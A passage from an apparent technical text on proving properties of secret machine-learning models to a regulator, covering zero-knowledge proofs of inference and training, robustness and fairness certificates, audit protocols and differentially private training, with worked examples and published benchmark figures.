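Again, $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 77 + 96 = 173$. If the verifier picks $Y = 5$, the vectors shrink to the single numbers 12 and 16, and their product equals $g_2(5) = 192$, as required. Each number is a sum of the original entries with publicly known multipliers. For example, $16 = 8\cdot5 - 10\cdot6 - 12\cdot7 + 15\cdot8$. The prover can therefore show that 16 is consistent with its commitment to the weights without listing them.

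If the prover had claimed 71, it would have had to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 71, such as $17 + 29X + 8X^2$. At $X = 3$ this gives 176 instead of 173, so the prover would start the next round with another false claim. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false claim leads to a true one in any given round with probability at most $2/p$. If this never happens, the prover must eventually open a commitment to a false value, which the commitment scheme prevents.

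A vector of 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. To check a whole matrix product, the verifier first combines its rows and columns at random, which reduces the product to a single sum. The final claim about a layer's input is also a claim about the previous layer's output, so the two parties can work backwards through the network until they reach the model's input, which the verifier knows. Cryptographers call this layer-by-layer scheme GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

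In this plain form, the polynomials and the final numbers leak information about the weights. Zero-knowledge versions add random masks to the polynomials and prove that the final values are correct without revealing them. Most systems also use the Fiat–Shamir technique, which replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of the messages so far, so that the prover can produce the whole proof by itself.

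### Functions that need a table

Activation functions and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, involve comparisons, exponentials and division. These are awkward to write as equations over whole numbers, so provers use a public table that lists the correct output for every possible rounded input. They then prove that each pair of input $a$ and output $b$ in the computation appears in the table.

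In the method that Liang and colleagues use, the verifier picks a random number $\rho$, which merges each pair into one number $s_i = a_i + \rho\, b_i$. The rows of the table become numbers $t_j$ in the same way. The prover counts how often the computation used each row, $m_j$, and shows that for a random $\beta$

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

If the computation contained a pair that is not in the table, the left side would have a term with no match on the right, and the two sides would differ for almost every $\beta$. The verifier must construct the table, because otherwise the prover could substitute a different function by changing the table's entries.

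Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time in Liang and colleagues' benchmarks of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Proving the large matrix products with the model's weights takes only 4 to 6 seconds of the total 41 to 59.

The rounding need not make the model noticeably worse. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) used tables with 65,536 entries and found no measurable loss in how well three language models predicted text. The proof applies to the rounded model, so the lender should use that version for its decisions too.

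### The cost of proving an answer

Published proving times are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the model, the length of the text and the hardware. The table combines measurements from two teams. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) reports times for zkLLM, a 2024 system, measured on the team's own machine, and a proof size taken from zkLLM's developers. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula et al., 2026) compares its system with an earlier one, zkGPT, on a server with 192 processor cores and 756 GB of memory.

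| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | – | One RTX 3090 GPU | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 64 | 192 cores | 148 s | 0.33 s | 109 kB |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | 64 | 192 cores | 31 s | 0.27 s | 269 kB |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | 256 | 192 cores | 89 s | 2.9 s | 2.1 MB |

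zkComposer is faster because it splits the network into parts and proves them at the same time. The prover commits to the values that pass from one part to the next, and the proofs on both sides of a boundary use the same commitment, so the parts have to fit together. Running GPT-2 on the 64 tokens took only 0.095 seconds on the same server, so even zkComposer took about 320 times as long to prove the answer as to compute it. It also needed 211 GB of memory. Proving the parts one after another reduced this to 32 GB but took 289 seconds.

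*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a system nearly 185 times as fast as the earlier ZKML. Wang lists its proving time for GPT-2 as 21.8 seconds on 32 processor threads, about a seventh of what Sanjaya and colleagues measured. The two figures may not cover the same work, since *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. It also says that zkLLM concentrates on particular components such as softmax. If that is right, proving an answer from Llama-2-7B in full takes longer than 388 seconds.

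DeepProve covers every token of an answer by proving that the finished text is the correct output, so it doesn't have to encode the token-by-token generation. Gailly and colleagues report that it proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and that checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Lagrange, the company that develops DeepProve, says it can prove GPT-2 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which would take about six minutes at 174 tokens a minute. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

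NanoZK also proves each layer separately, but Wang measured complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128, a sixth of GPT-2's. Proving a block of that width took 94 seconds on a single processor with 64 GB of memory. Wang projects that proving GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes on one GPU or 2 minutes on twelve. Checking the proof would take about 6 minutes on a single thread, even though the proof is short.

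A start-up called Attestable announced much faster proofs in August 2026. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* says the company reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU with a 16,000-token sequence. The company had not named its proof system or published what others would need to repeat the test. The speed may well be real, but a regulator cannot rely on a proof without knowing why a false one would be rejected.

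The lender's credit model is far smaller than any of these. noze quotes another 2026 paper in which a small neural network took 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove. At that speed, proving every loan decision would be practical. Proving a parity gap on 19,200 applicants from each of two groups would take about six and a half hours if the lender proved each decision separately.

### Why proving training costs so much more

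To prove how it trained a model, the lender commits to the dataset and shows that a stated algorithm produced the committed weights from that dataset. Every training step adds equations for running the model, calculating how each weight affected the error, and updating the weights, so the proof grows with the length of the training run.

Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes 882 seconds to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues. Checking the proof takes 0.13 seconds. Proving a run of 1,000 iterations would take 245 hours, or just over ten days. The image classifier in the earlier example about training logs took 78,000 steps, which would take more than two years to prove at Kaizen's speed.

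*zkLoRA* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to LoRA, a more limited form of training in which the developer leaves a language model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent governance analyses describe zero-knowledge proofs of training for the largest models as promising but currently impractical.

A lender that only needs to prove a parity gap can avoid the computation required to prove how the model was trained. A claim of differential privacy does depend on the training, but proving it may be feasible for a small model with a short training run.

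### Certifying the result of training

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving each step by proving how well the finished model performs. Their protocol, zkLLMPoT, follows the order that Luck and colleagues recommended for fairness audits, which keeps the trainer from tuning the model to the test:

1. The auditor chooses a score, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and the range of acceptable values.
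2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on those texts.

The time needed for a proof doesn't depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues report that on an A100 GPU, a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Creating the commitment takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the trainer can reuse it in later audits.

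These proving times are sums of separate benchmarks of the model's operations on artificial data, not measurements of one complete proof. Each covers only one text. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of texts, proving a test on 1,000 texts would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models.

Although the name stands for "proof of training", the proof contains no information about how the weights were produced. It would be just as valid if the trainer had stolen the model, used forbidden data or ignored the stated privacy settings. For example, it can show that a model predicts medical text well, but not that the developer trained it on medical text.

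The auditor can use other scores instead, but they have similar limits. Liang and colleagues propose a fairness score that measures the difference in error between two sets of texts, not the demographic parity gap. Their privacy score measures how well the model predicts one particular text. Like the privacy audits described earlier, it can suggest memorisation but cannot rule it out.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

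Anchuri and colleagues gave up the requirement to prove every step, which reduced the prover's extra work to milliseconds. In their protocol of March 2026, the provider commits to the weights in advance. When it answers a query, it also commits to the trace, meaning every intermediate value in the computation. The verifier then picks a random path through the network from an output value back to the input. For each value $a_j$ on the path, the provider reveals the values $a_i$ that feed into it and the corresponding weights $w_{ij}$, and the verifier checks that

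$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. Checking single values at random would work less well, because two related models often behave almost identically in their early layers and differ mainly in the later ones. A complete path has to pass through those layers.

On Llama-2-7B, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The verifier needed 12.4 milliseconds, and the provider sent about 3.4 MB.

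The guarantee covers a provider that secretly runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. The probability of missing such a swap is at most the rate at which the two models give clearly different answers without clearly different traces, plus the rate at which the path test misses a clear difference in traces. Anchuri and colleagues estimated both rates by experiment. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version on 25 texts and found detectable differences in every block of the network. They also tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B by optimisation, and none of about 3.5 million test paths came close to passing.

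Cheating is harder to catch when the provider does not substitute a whole model. If the provider runs the right model but changes one value in a layer of $N$ values, a random path finds the change with probability at most $1/N$. For a layer of 4,096 values, the verifier would need at least 12,300 random paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues argue that their guarantee extends to arbitrary cheating when the model gives only yes-or-no answers, because the only possible lie is to flip the answer. This argument is hard to accept for loan decisions, because changing one internal value may be enough to flip a decision.

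The protocol suits a provider that answers millions of queries and would face a large penalty if caught, because even a small chance of detection per query adds up. But a lender using it could not keep its weights secret, because it would have to reveal the weights along each path. If a layer has 64 neurons, it takes about 300 random paths on average to reveal every weight leading into it. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs for the revealed values, which would take more work but still much less than proving the entire computation.

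Another protocol uses two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree about an answer, the verifier narrows the dispute down round by round until it can tell which server is wrong. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, but the lender would have to give its model to both servers.

Wang also suggests that verifiers with little time check only the proofs for the most influential layers. Checking half of GPT-2's layers this way covered 65% of the model's total sensitivity to changes, compared with 54% for a random half. A provider that knew which layers the verifier would skip could cheat in those, so this works only as a spot check.

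*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) shows that systems that already hide a user's prompt from the provider can also give some guarantees about the computation while processing only a few extra tokens. This is attractive mainly to someone who already uses private inference.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

All the full proofs described so far show that the prover carried out a rounded calculation exactly, but they do not directly show how close the result is to what the model would give without rounding. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of GKR that proves this closeness. Let $C(x)$ be the exact result and $y$ the prover's claim. For two tolerances $\Delta_0 < \Delta$, the verifier always accepts an honest prover if $|y - C(x)| \le \Delta_0$, and rejects with high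 probability if $|y - C(x)| > \Delta$. If the error falls between the two tolerances, the verifier may accept or reject.

The prover and the verifier both round their numbers, so every check must tolerate a small error. A dishonest prover could use these tolerances to shrink a large error a little in each round until it disappeared. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the tolerances in reverse order, starting from the input layer, so that an error larger than $\Delta$ in the output very probably leaves a detectable error at every later step. The precision their analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

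This result is theoretical, and its practical speed is not yet known. It would also leave some loan decisions unresolved. If the cut-off is 0.620 and the lender proves that an applicant's exact score is within 0.001 of 0.6204, the exact score could be above or below the cut-off. The parties would have to agree to use the rounded score or have a person decide such cases.

### What a valid proof leaves open

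A valid proof shows that the committed weights, run through a stated architecture, produced a stated output from a stated input. A lender that commits to an unfair model can still produce a valid proof for every decision. As with hardware attestation, the regulator has to match the commitment to the audited model, and an applicant has to check that the input is her application. The proof also doesn't cover any preprocessing or cut-off that the equations leave out.

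The model's architecture is usually public. In the systems of Sanjaya et al. and Liang et al., the verifier learns the number and size of the layers but not the weights. A lender that considers its architecture a trade secret would need a different scheme.

The equations also have to describe the model correctly, which Wang's security theorem assumes. If a programmer forgets the condition on the remainder in the rounding step, a dishonest prover can replace 0.155 with 0.9 and still produce a valid proof. So the regulator needs someone to review the equations, just as it needs someone to review the measuring program in a TEE.

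Security then depends on the cryptography. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their protocol, or roughly a one in $10^{38}$ chance of a successful forgery. This assumes that nobody can efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem, and the commitments in both zkLLMPoT and NanoZK rely on the same assumption. A large quantum computer could solve the problem efficiently, and Wang notes that NanoZK's proofs are not secure against one.

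If someone solved this problem, a prover could open its commitments to false values and forge a proof of any claim. The lender's weights would still stay secret in Liang and colleagues' design, because the random masks make a commitment look the same whatever it contains. A regulator that wants to rely on a proof years later should record the date it received the proof, so that it can rule out a later forgery.

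Sanjaya and colleagues cite recent work showing that replacing the verifier's random choices with hashes can be unsafe if the proved computation has enough layers to carry out the hashing and commitment steps itself. They assume that the systems they build on have too few layers to do this. A regulator that takes part in the protocol live can avoid this problem by supplying its own random choices, but other verifiers would then have to trust that it chose them at random.

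## Proving robustness and fairness of a secret model

Local robustness covers infinitely many altered versions of an application, so the lender cannot prove it one decision at a time. Instead, the lender needs a certificate, a finite mathematical argument that covers every case. It can search for the certificate on its own machines without cryptography, then prove to the regulator only that the certificate is valid. This can save a lot of computation, because checking a certificate is often far easier than finding one. The regulator's assurance is no weaker, because a false certificate fails the check however the lender found it.

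### How CROWN bounds a network

CROWN, a 2018 algorithm that many current verification tools build on, encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. The minimum and maximum of a linear function over a range of inputs are easy to find.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2,\qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2,\qquad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + 1$$

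Here $s$ is the score for approval minus the score for refusal, so the lender approves if $s$ is positive. For the application $(2, 1)$, $s = 3 - 1 + 1 = 3$. The lender wants to show that $s$ stays positive when each input changes by up to 1, which means $x_1$ can be anywhere from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ anywhere from 0 to 2.

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Since $z_1$ is at least 1 and $z_2$ is at most 3, $s$ is at least $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$, which is inconclusive. This bound is too loose because $z_1$ equals 1 only when $x_1 = 1$, while $z_2$ equals 3 only when $x_1 = 3$.

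CROWN avoids this by writing everything in terms of the inputs. The first neuron is always positive, so its output is just $x_1 + x_2$. The second can have either sign, so CROWN replaces its ReLU with the straight line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(3, 3)$, which is never below the ReLU in that range:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) \le 0.75\,z_2 + 0.75$$

Substituting this gives

$$s \;\ge\; (x_1+x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1-x_2) - 0.75 + 1 \;=\; 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 + 0.25$$

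The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, where it equals 0.5. The lender therefore approves every application in the range.

The true minimum of $s$ is 1, so the bound is somewhat loose, and a loose bound can fail to certify a robust decision. If the constant at the end of the network were 0.25 instead of 1, the true minimum would be 0.25 and the decision would still be robust, but CROWN's bound would be −0.25, which is too low to certify it.

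Larger networks take more passes. CROWN finds the range of each neuron in a layer by working backwards from that layer to the input, replacing activations with lines. It then uses these ranges to choose the lines for the next layer.

### Proving the bound without showing the weights

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves CROWN certificates in zero knowledge. The application, the permitted change and the architecture are public. The lender first runs CROWN outside the proof, using whole-number arithmetic, and commits to the weights and all intermediate results. It then proves that each substitution used the committed weights, that each line bounds its neuron, and that the final bound has the right sign.

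The proof leaves out the search for the lines. For a ReLU, it only has to show that the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. In the example, $0.75 \times (-1) + 0.75 = 0$ and $0.75 \times 3 + 0.75 = 3$. Because a ReLU bends only upwards, a line that meets it at both ends of the range cannot pass below it in between.

Sigmoid and tanh are harder, because these S-shaped functions bend both ways. Suppose the lender claims that the line $h(z) = az + b$ stays on or above $\sigma(z)$ for all $z$ from $l$ to $u$. The gap between line and curve can be smallest only at an end of the range or where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped curve has a given slope at no more than two points, $z_1 \le 0 \le z_2$, so four checks are enough:

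$$h(l)\ge\sigma(l),\quad h(u)\ge\sigma(u),\quad h(z_1)\ge\sigma(z_1),\quad (u-z_2)\bigl(h(z_2)-\sigma(z_2)\bigr)\ge 0$$

The line joining the ends of tanh between −1.5 and 0.2 has a slope of about 0.649, and tanh has this slope at ±0.682.

| Point | Line | tanh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l=-1.5$ | −0.905 | −0.905 | Equal, passes |
| $u=0.2$ | 0.197 | 0.197 | Equal, passes |
| $z_1=-0.682$ | −0.375 | −0.593 | Line above, passes |
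| $z_2=0.682$ | 0.510 | 0.593 | Line below, but $z_2$ is beyond $u$, passes |

The line falls below the curve at $z_2$, but that point is outside the range, where the bound need not hold. Both factors in the fourth condition are negative, so their product is positive. If $z_2$ were inside the range, the first factor would be positive and the same line would fail the condition. The lender could instead state whether $z_2$ is inside the range and prove the matching condition, but this would reveal something about $l$ and $u$, and so about the weights. With the product, the proof looks the same whether $z_2$ is inside or outside the range.

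Table lookups take up most of PANDA's proving time. PANDA uses them to prove values of tanh and to prove that a number is not negative, which it must do for every inequality, every rounding remainder and the sign of every entry in CROWN's matrices. In Zhong and colleagues' breakdown, lookups took 62% of the proving time for a three-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, and up to 98% for networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. Matrix products never took more than 8%.

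| Network | Activation | CROWN alone | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 neurons | ReLU | 0.13 ms | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| Medical queries, 2 layers of 128 | ReLU | 0.13 ms | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters. Zhong and colleagues summarise their results as taking about 5 minutes to prove and 10 seconds to check. Even checking takes about 20 times as long as running CROWN, so a regulator that already had the weights would do better to run CROWN itself.

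They timed a version of the software that does not hide the weights, and they expect full zero knowledge to multiply the proving time by a small constant. Rounding is a more serious gap, because they have not proved that a certificate in rounded arithmetic implies robustness, even for the rounded network. They tested PANDA only on inputs that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA certified all of them. This shows that rounding did not block true claims in those tests, but the tests could not have revealed a false claim that passed. A dishonest lender might look for weights that exploit the rounding.

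Azkaban, a system other researchers developed at the same time, provably accounts for rounding. Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower than PANDA and produces much larger proofs, but a regulator that distrusts the lender may well prefer it.

### From one application to a thousand

Each PANDA proof covers one application and one size of change. At 5 minutes per proof, 1,000 applications would take about 83 hours. The lender can reuse the commitment to its weights, but the neurons' ranges and the lines depend on the application, and Zhong and colleagues don't describe a way to prove several applications together. Each proof ran on a single core, so the lender could spread the work over many processors, but each proof used up to 72 GiB of memory.

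A credit model is probably closer in size to the medical-query network, for which 1,000 proofs would take about 6.4 hours. Much of that time is overhead that doesn't depend on the network's size. Increasing a two-layer digit network from 20 to 1,024 neurons per hidden layer makes it about 50 times as large, but only raises the proving time from 23 to 42 seconds. A single proof covering many applications could probably share this overhead among them.

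As in a fairness audit, the regulator should draw the applications after the lender commits to its model and count every failure to certify. Otherwise the lender can show the certificates it obtained and omit the failures. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, CROWN certified 54 of 100 inputs for the medical-query network but only 3 of 100 for a network that detects text written by bots. Some of the other 97 decisions may be robust even though CROWN could not certify them.

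Protected hardware is cheaper. An enclave can sign the model's robust accuracy, though that score holds only for the attack used. It could also run CROWN on the secret weights and sign the number of certified decisions. For the largest ReLU network above, 1,000 certificates would take a little over 7 minutes, plus the overhead of the protected hardware. That number would not depend on any attack, but the regulator would have to trust the chip and whoever guards it. For a lender that already rents such a machine, protected hardware seems the better choice.

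PANDA also reveals the application to anyone who checks the proof. That is fine if the proof goes only to Ms Jones, but not if the lender publishes it. SecureCROWN, another 2026 system, lets the data's owner hide both the input and the permitted change from the model's owner. But it assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and outsiders cannot check the result, so it gives little protection against a lender that cheats.

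### When the weights need not be secret

If the lender can show the regulator its model's weights, the regulator can run a robustness verifier itself. But verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug could cause one to report that a fragile decision is robust. Some verifiers therefore also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

The small network shows how this works. With a final constant of 0.25, CROWN could not certify the decision. A more thorough verifier splits the problem according to the sign of $z_2$:

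- If $z_2 \ge 0$, then $s = (x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)+0.25 = 2x_2 + 0.25$, which is at least 0.25 because $x_2 \ge 0$.
- If $z_2 < 0$, then $s = x_1 + x_2 + 0.25$, which is at least 1.25 because $x_1 \ge 1$ and $x_2 \ge 0$.

The proof lists the cases and, for each one, the multiples of the known limits that add up to the bound. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are correct. These checks do not depend on why the verifier split on $z_2$. In 2025, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer presented a system for generating and checking such proofs.

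Each split can double the number of cases, so both the search and the proof can become exponentially long. CROWN avoids this by accepting looser bounds, which makes it much easier to combine with zero-knowledge proofs.

### Individual fairness

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) proves local individual fairness. This means that the decision on an application stays the same whatever the applicant's sensitive features, such as sex, as long as the other features change by no more than a distance $r$. The lender fixes each possible value of the sensitive features in turn, finds the distance within which the decision holds, as for local robustness, and reports the smallest distance. If the decision on Ms Jones's application holds within 0.30 for a woman and 0.22 for a man, the lender reports 0.22 on her certificate.

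A ReLU network divides the space of possible applications into regions with flat sides and is linear within each region. FairProof starts in the region that contains the application and keeps crossing the nearest side it has not yet crossed, until it reaches a side where the decision changes. The lender does this search outside the proof. The proof covers only the regions visited and checks that the first one contains the application, that neighbouring regions differ in exactly one neuron, that the distances are right, that the lender always took the nearest side, and that the last side is a decision boundary.

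FairProof simplifies the distance calculation by measuring the distance to the whole plane that contains a side, which can be nearer than the side itself. The reported $r$ is therefore never too large but may be too small, so FairProof can fail to prove that a model meets a required distance even when it does.

On a German credit dataset, a proof took about 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kB. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons. FairProof also reveals the number of sides it examined, which leaks a little information about the model.

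The method does not scale well, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhong and colleagues reimplemented the preparatory phase and ran FairProof on one of its own networks. FairProof took 66 seconds, compared with 35 for PANDA. On a digit network with 20 hidden neurons, preparation took 32 minutes. Of the five proofs they then attempted, four ran for more than an hour and one ran out of memory at 512 GiB.

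Individual fairness also does little to constrain approval rates. A model that never sees the applicant's sex satisfies the definition wherever it is robust, yet it could refuse women far more often than men because of features that correlate with sex.

### Group fairness from the weights

*FairZK* takes a different approach. It proves a bound on group fairness from the weights and a few statistics about applicants, without running the model on anyone. For each feature $i$, the verifier needs the difference between the two groups' averages, $d_i$, and the furthest that any applicant is from their own group's average, $c_i$. These could come from public statistics or from a separate proof about a private dataset. For a logistic regression with weights $w_i$, the bound is

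$$\bigl|\text{average score of } a - \text{average score of } b\bigr| \;\le\; \tfrac14\Bigl|\sum_i w_i d_i\Bigr| + \tfrac12\sum_i |w_i|\,c_i$$

The fraction ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid that turns the weighted sum into a score. Suppose a model has weights 2 and −3, the groups' averages differ by 0.05 and −0.02, and no applicant is more than 0.6 from their group's average on either feature. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 1.5, so the bound is 1.54. But the difference can never exceed 1, because the scores lie between 0 and 1. The second term would stay at 1.5 even if the two groups had identical data, because it allows for the worst possible spread of individuals within each group.

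Neural networks have the same problem at every layer. There the bound also uses the spectral norm of each weight matrix $W$, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $WW^{\mathsf T}$. The lender finds the eigenvalues outside the proof, and the proof checks them by multiplication. If

$$WW^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

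the lender supplies the eigenvalue 3 with the vector $(1, 1)$ and the eigenvalue 1 with the vector $(1, -1)$. Multiplying the matrix by each vector gives 3 times the first and 1 times the second, as claimed. A dishonest lender might list the eigenvalue 1 twice to get a smaller norm. The proof prevents this by also checking that all the vectors are perpendicular to one another, within a small allowance for rounding.

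For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about a thousandth of the estimated time needed to prove the whole eigenvalue calculation. On one core of a laptop, *FairZK* proved the bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Checking the proof took only 16 seconds, but the proof was large, at 1.2 GB.

The bounds are too loose to use as limits on a gap. Each of the 18 models for which the paper reports bounds has a bound above 1.

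| Dataset and model | Measured parity gap | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| Income, neural network | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Income, neural network trained for more fairness | 0.007 | 54.79 |
| German credit, neural network | 0.014 | 301.22 |

All of these models, however fair, would fail a threshold of 0.05. *FairZK* acknowledges the problem and suggests using the bound as a relative score, for instance by comparing it with the scores of public models of the same architecture. Within each dataset, fairer models had lower scores, but the differences can be slight. Of the two income networks in the table, the fairer one has a gap about 14 times smaller but a score only 4% lower.

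The bound also applies to average scores, whereas a lender approves everyone above a cut-off, so the test can give the wrong result for both fair and unfair models. If every member of group *a* scores 0.51 and every member of group *b* scores 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender approves all of group *a* and none of group *b*. A dishonest lender can exploit this by dividing all the weights of a logistic regression by 100, which pulls every score towards 0.5 without moving any score across it. The decisions stay the same, but a bound of 10 shrinks to 0.1.

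For a small credit model, the lender can avoid these problems by proving the decisions themselves. As a baseline, *FairZK* proved a three-layer network's outputs for all 45,222 people in the income dataset together. The proof took 40 seconds to produce and 1.4 seconds to check. This method gives the exact gap on that dataset.

### Group fairness of the decisions customers receive

The people who later apply may differ from those in even a well-chosen test set. *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), an earlier version of *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, extends the proof to the lender's real decisions. The main form of the proof covers the demographic parity gap, with a public threshold $\theta$, and variants cover metrics such as equalised odds.

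OATH works in three phases:

1. Certification: the lender commits to its model and a calibration dataset, then proves that the gap on that dataset is at most $\theta$.
2. Service: Ms Jones signs her application and sends it to the lender, which returns a signed decision. She sends the auditor a hash of both, which tells the auditor nothing about their content.
3. Audit: the lender commits to all the applications and decisions, and proves that the gap across them is at most $\theta$. For a random sample, it also proves that the certified model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

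The signatures settle disputes when a record fails the audit, because the lender can produce the application Ms Jones signed and she can produce the decision the lender signed.

With OATH, applicants do not have to wait for a zero-knowledge proof. Their exchange with the lender takes 0.23 seconds regardless of the model, whereas FairProof takes about 4 minutes on a network with 130 parameters. The audit sample stays roughly the same size however many customers the lender has. According to *FairZK*, OATH checks 7,600 decisions out of a million. If the lender had falsified 0.1% of its records, a sample of that size would have about a 0.05% chance of missing them all.

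Audit time depends heavily on the model. Franzese and colleagues report an average of 0.0058 seconds per decision for a network with 130 parameters, or about 1.6 hours for a million decisions. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the average is 9.7 seconds per decision, or about 112 days for a million. A lender could easily run the first audit, but the second takes too long to run regularly.

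The audited gap is calculated from real decisions, so a model does not fail because a bound is loose, as it can with FairZK. It can still fail by chance if few members of one group applied in the period. The lender also cannot gain much by choosing a calibration dataset that makes the model look fairer, because the audit will show the larger gap among real applicants.

To meet the threshold, Franzese and colleagues have the lender set a separate cut-off for each group, which anti-discrimination law may forbid in lending. The proof would also accept a single cut-off if the gap were small enough. In either case, each application must state the applicant's group, and the system relies on applicants answering truthfully.

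The guarantee also assumes that the lender cannot invent applicants or collude with real ones. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply and the lender approves 62% of group *a* and 55% of group *b*. If the lender invented 190 more members of group *b* and approved them all, that group's rate would rise to 62%, hiding the gap, and every signature, hash and proof would still be valid. Someone other than the lender therefore has to confirm that each applicant is a real person, for example by issuing the keys that applicants sign with.

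## Proving that training was differentially private

Proofs of robustness and fairness can start from the finished weights or the model's decisions, but a privacy proof has to cover the training itself, because queries alone cannot establish differential privacy if the trainer is determined to cheat. Trainers have a reason to cheat, since the noise that protects customers also makes the model less accurate and can interfere with other defences. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* cites a 2026 study of Apple's privacy system that found one component running with differential privacy switched off.

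### What DP-SGD does at each step

DP-SGD trains a model in many small steps. Each step uses a random batch of records. For each record, the program computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error on that record. It then does three things:

1. It clips the gradients, scaling down any that is longer than a limit $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
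2. It adds up the clipped gradients $\bar g_i$ and adds noise $z_t$ to the total.
3. It divides the result by the batch size $B$ and uses it to update the weights $w_t$.

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\Bigl(\sum_i \bar g_i + z_t\Bigr), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A public accounting method converts $\sigma$, the batch size, the number of steps and $\delta$ into a total $\varepsilon$. The regulator can do this calculation itself, but it needs evidence that the lender really used these settings:

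- Limited influence: the lender clipped every record's gradient separately.
- Enough noise: every step added noise of the stated size.
- Unbiased noise: the lender did not choose the noise, for example by training with a hundred random seeds and keeping the most accurate model.
- Random batches: the lender did not use some records more often than the accounting assumes. With 60,000 records and 55 batches of 4,096, a record takes part in about four steps on average. If Ms Jones's file were in all 55, she would have much less protection than $\varepsilon$ suggests.

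### Noise that neither side controls

The lender may know the noise, because it already has the data, but it must not choose it. The regulator must not know the noise, because it could then subtract it and undo the protection. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, solve this with a seed to which both sides contribute:

1. The lender picks a random number $k$ and sends the regulator a commitment to it.
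2. The regulator picks a random number $r$, signs it together with the commitment, and sends both $r$ and the signature to the lender.
3. The lender computes the seed $s = k \oplus r$, where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $k$ for which the matching bit of $r$ is 1.

If $k$ is 1011 and $r$ is 0110, the seed is 1101. The lender fixed $k$ before it saw $r$, so it could not control the seed, and the regulator never sees $k$. The seed is random as long as either side picked its number at random. The lender later proves that all the randomness in training came from this seed.

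A generator expands the seed into numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The Box–Muller formula turns each pair into two independent draws from a standard bell curve:

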